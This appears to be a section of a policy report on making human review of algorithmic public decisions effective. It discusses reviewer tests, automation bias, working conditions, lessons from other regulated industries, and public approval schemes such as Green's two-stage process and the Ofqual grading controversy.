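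ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists a different exercise, "mystery shopping", as an option. A reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information, which can show how easily they give up a sound judgment. An agency should do this only with invented cases, since a reviewer misled about a real claim could refuse someone money they are owed.

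### Other measures and what they miss

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Whether a slower reviewer looked at the right things |
| Override rate | A reviewer who almost never disagrees, or a sudden change | Whether the overrides and agreements were right |
| Second review of a sample | Mistakes that one reviewer makes and another does not | Mistakes that both make, for instance because the file lacks a document |
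| The same cases decided without the system | Whether the system improves staff decisions | Slow effects, such as staff losing skills over several years |
| Results by group | Errors that reviewers miss more often for some people | Gaps too small for the sample, and groups the agency does not record |

Speed and confidence can improve while accuracy barely changes, as they did with a new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. An agency that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the display a success.

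*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes tests for people who review AI systems that write software. It compares the reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and concludes that someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing. That conclusion is reasonable after thousands of cases, but not after a few dozen. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a batch of 50 outputs has a 60% chance of containing no errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine to check for rubber-stamping, which would also help with small batches.

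A second reviewer can work in sequence, seeing the first reviewer's decision, or in parallel, with neither seeing the other's answer. A reviewer who sees the first decision may defer to it, much as people defer to a computer. EDPS considers sequential review well suited to decisions that allow time for deliberation, and says parallel review encourages independent thinking. Parallel review also lets an agency estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors in a sample and the second finds 50, including 20 of the same ones. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 100. Together they found 70, leaving about 30. The real number of missed errors is higher if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

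Comparing results by group takes a large sample. If reviewers catch 14 of 40 inserted errors that concern a minority group (35%) and 76 of the other 160 (47.5%), the gap looks serious but could easily be due to chance. With 200 errors in each group, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same gap. Green recommends tracking overrides after launch to check for racial disparities. This is cheaper, but it cannot show which overrides were right.

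Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. People can take over when the AI fails, they can detect its errors, or they and the AI can do better together than either would alone. Inserting errors tests only the second. To test the first, an agency could switch the system off for a day and see whether staff can manage. Testing the third requires giving the same cases to staff alone, the system alone, and staff with the system.

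### Improving the reviewers' working conditions

If reviewers do badly on these tests, the agency has to work out what to change. EDPS sets out measures for organisations and designers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked reviewers what would help.

In one study, 12 people with experience of marking students' work oversaw an AI that had marked 82 answers. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking everything again, and later judged this inefficient. Many felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant looked for answers the AI had marked too generously and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI might fail unfairly, and had a better experience. Reviewers may neglect errors in people's favour if they feel bad about correcting them.

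The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. They grouped borderline answers together, and some removed the "accept" button for individual answers because it tempted them to mark each one again. These designs could help someone looking for faults in the AI's marking as a whole, but they would be poor for reviewing benefit refusals, where someone needs to read each claimant's file.

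| Measure | Proposed by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time for each case | EDPS | Indirect: research on aviation links time pressure to automation bias |
| Training with examples of the system's failures | EDPS | Some: research on process control found that it can reduce automation bias |
| Explanations of outputs | EDPS | Mixed: they reduce overreliance in some experiments and increase it in others |
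| Fictional cases with immediate feedback | EDPS | In use in X-ray screening, but EDPS gives no figures for the effect |
| Stable contracts and healthy working hours | EDPS | Proposed only |
| Grouped cases and no "accept" button | Faas and colleagues | Proposed only: the study did not measure error detection |
| Freedom to override without fear of consequences | EDPS | Proposed only, though staff who put their employer's interests first show the need for it |
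| A manual process to fall back on | ICO | Proposed only |

A reviewer who finds the same fault in ten files needs a way to pause the system as well as correct the ten decisions. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long staff can process cases manually while developers fix the fault. An agency without enough staff trained for manual work could not use the right to pause the system, even if its rules clearly granted it.

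Reviewers may also be afraid to use the power they have. According to Crootof and colleagues, many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The company that makes the algorithm insists that its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Yet researchers worry that the tool wrongly flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs. Better training would do little to help a doctor overrule the score while the threat of prosecution remains.

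### Railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices

Some industries have regulated people and machines together for decades. Crootof and colleagues describe three American examples.

The railway regulator sets detailed rules for systems that stop a train automatically. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, so that she does not lose track of what is happening. They must also give her adequate warning before she has to act, and tell her what the system has done and why. Displays may use no more than seven colours. Companies must record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience.

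The nuclear regulator relies on licensing. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an instrument wrongly showed that an open valve was closed. Certain applicants who want to build a reactor must now submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles", and a 563-page guide explains what that involves. The medical device regulator also uses licensing, but its guidance is more general because users and surroundings vary more. For certain devices, manufacturers must test whether intended users can operate them effectively, and under the guidance they should consider conditions such as poor light and noise.

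The railway rule on assumptions would be easy to copy. A benefits agency could state before launch that it expects reviewers to catch 60% of errors, and would have to explain the shortfall if a test showed 45%. The device rule would mean testing the screen with caseworkers who have a normal workload and are interrupted by phone calls.

Other parts are harder to transfer. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy and costly regulation may be less justified where lives are not at stake. Success is also easier to define on a railway, where everyone agrees that a crash is bad. If the reviewer is meant to protect fairness or dignity, a regulator first has to decide what counts as success, and people disagree about that.

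### Green's two stages

Better review cannot fix a system that should not exist, and it may be unclear who could stop it. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes a role-play in which participants acted as developers, reviewers and people subject to decisions in real healthcare and welfare cases. Every group, even the developers, felt unable to prevent the system from being built and used, and each tended to assume the others had more control. A role-play is weak evidence about real organisations, but it suggests how a bad system could go ahead while everyone waits for someone else to object.

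Green would require agencies to get permission to use an algorithm. In the first stage, the agency would write a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. The EDPS takes a similar view, and gives emotion recognition in recruitment as an example of a system to reject outright. For other uses, the agency would have to show how far the decision requires individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task.

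| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, Green would let an algorithm assist only if rigorous research shows that it helps. In the bottom-left cell, he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

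If people are to work with the algorithm, the report must also show that the proposed review is effective. Green suggests testing it in laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the system. The agency must also plan how to monitor reviewers after launch. Everyone should assume that the review is ineffective until evidence shows otherwise.

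In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency cannot use the algorithm without approval. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments that want to use surveillance technology must publish a report on it, which the city council discusses at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and justifies its final rule in light of them. This gives the public less power than the Cambridge model because the agency still makes the decision, although courts can check whether it responded to the comments.

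Laboratory tests cannot measure some real-world outcomes, and Green's plan does not fully solve this problem. The Colorado trial, for example, judged a risk score by children's hospital admissions. An approving body could therefore permit a small randomised trial before it decides on full use. It could also make every approval expire after a year unless new tests meet standards it set at the start.

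### Institutionalised distrust and advisers without power

The legal scholar Johann Laux starts from the possibility that the overseers themselves are incompetent or biased. His "institutionalised distrust" borrows from the idea that democracies earn trust by planning for officials to fail. EDPS summarises his six principles:

- organisations justify the system in a detailed report
- auditors and review panels serve limited terms or rotate
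- several people or bodies share oversight decisions
- each body has a narrow mandate
- people can challenge institutions in court
- the public can see how oversight works and how it performed in tests

Laux and Green agree on written justification and evidence. Green's plan gives the public power mainly over the decision to adopt a system, whereas Laux's principles also apply to the people who oversee it afterwards. An auditor who was independent at launch may be less so after five years of working with the same agency. But none of Laux's six principles gives the public a vote on whether to use the system. EDPS adds that the approach may fail if an organisation's unwritten norms are biased, since several people who share a prejudice can all approve the same unfair decision.

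Putting outsiders or affected people on a committee does not by itself give them control, as Amsterdam's Participation Council found. Another example is Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to adjust grades in line with each school's past results when the pandemic stopped exams in 2020. A strong pupil could get a lower grade because earlier pupils at the same school had done poorly. According to EDPS, about 40% of results were lower than teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged pupils suffered disproportionately.

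Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged with the offer only to a limited extent. An adviser who can neither change a decision nor speak about it in public has almost no influence if the regulator disagrees. The government dropped the calculated grades only after protests, within days of publishing the A-level results. By then, universities had already turned some applicants away.

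A body with real power would need the authority to see the evidence, publish its objections and withhold approval. Affected people could hold some of its seats. But pupils at strong and weak schools had different interests in Ofqual's algorithm, so a few pupils could not have represented them all.

### Objections to public approval

Delaying approval can hurt people. If a system would prevent 50 wrongful refusals a month, a six-month approval process leaves 300 people wrongly refused. If it would cause 50 wrongful refusals a month, stopping it spares 50 people for every month it would have run. Nobody knows which kind of system it is before testing, so the delay is easiest to justify when the agency uses it to test. Ofqual had only a few months between the cancelled exams and the results, which was too short for a long public process, but it could still have let the statisticians speak freely.

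Testing takes a moderate amount of staff time for a large agency. Reviewing 600 inserted cases for 15 minutes each takes 150 hours, and if each case takes an hour to prepare, the total is 750 hours. Reviewing 10,000 real cases at the same pace takes 2,500 hours. An agency that decides a few hundred cases a year could not do this alone, but agencies that use the same software could share test cases. Green would also require approval only above a certain level of risk.

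Capture is a more serious problem. The agency writes the justification for a system it already wants, perhaps with help from the company selling it. Public comment procedures favour organisations that can pay someone to write comments, as the US Chamber of Commerce did in Colorado. An independent body could run the tests instead, and rotating the auditors, as Laux suggests, would make it harder for agencies to win them over. However, an auditor may then have to leave just after learning how the system works.

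Public participation may be low, and Green himself calls robust participation an "open challenge". A council can vote even if nobody attends the meeting, but it will then hear mostly from the agency. Paid panels and interviews with claimants would help. High turnout also carries a risk, because most voters do not claim benefits and may approve intrusive checks on those who do. Public approval therefore needs limits that a majority cannot remove, such as Green's bans on certain uses and the right to go to court.

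The strongest objection is that rejecting a system leaves the existing human decisions in place. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its decisions in other ways. That is true, but rejection does not oblige anyone to do so, as Amsterdam's delays after Smart Check showed. An approving body could require the agency to test its present staff on the same inserted cases as the new system. If the body then rejected the system, it would know how many errors the staff were making and could set a deadline for the agency to reduce them.
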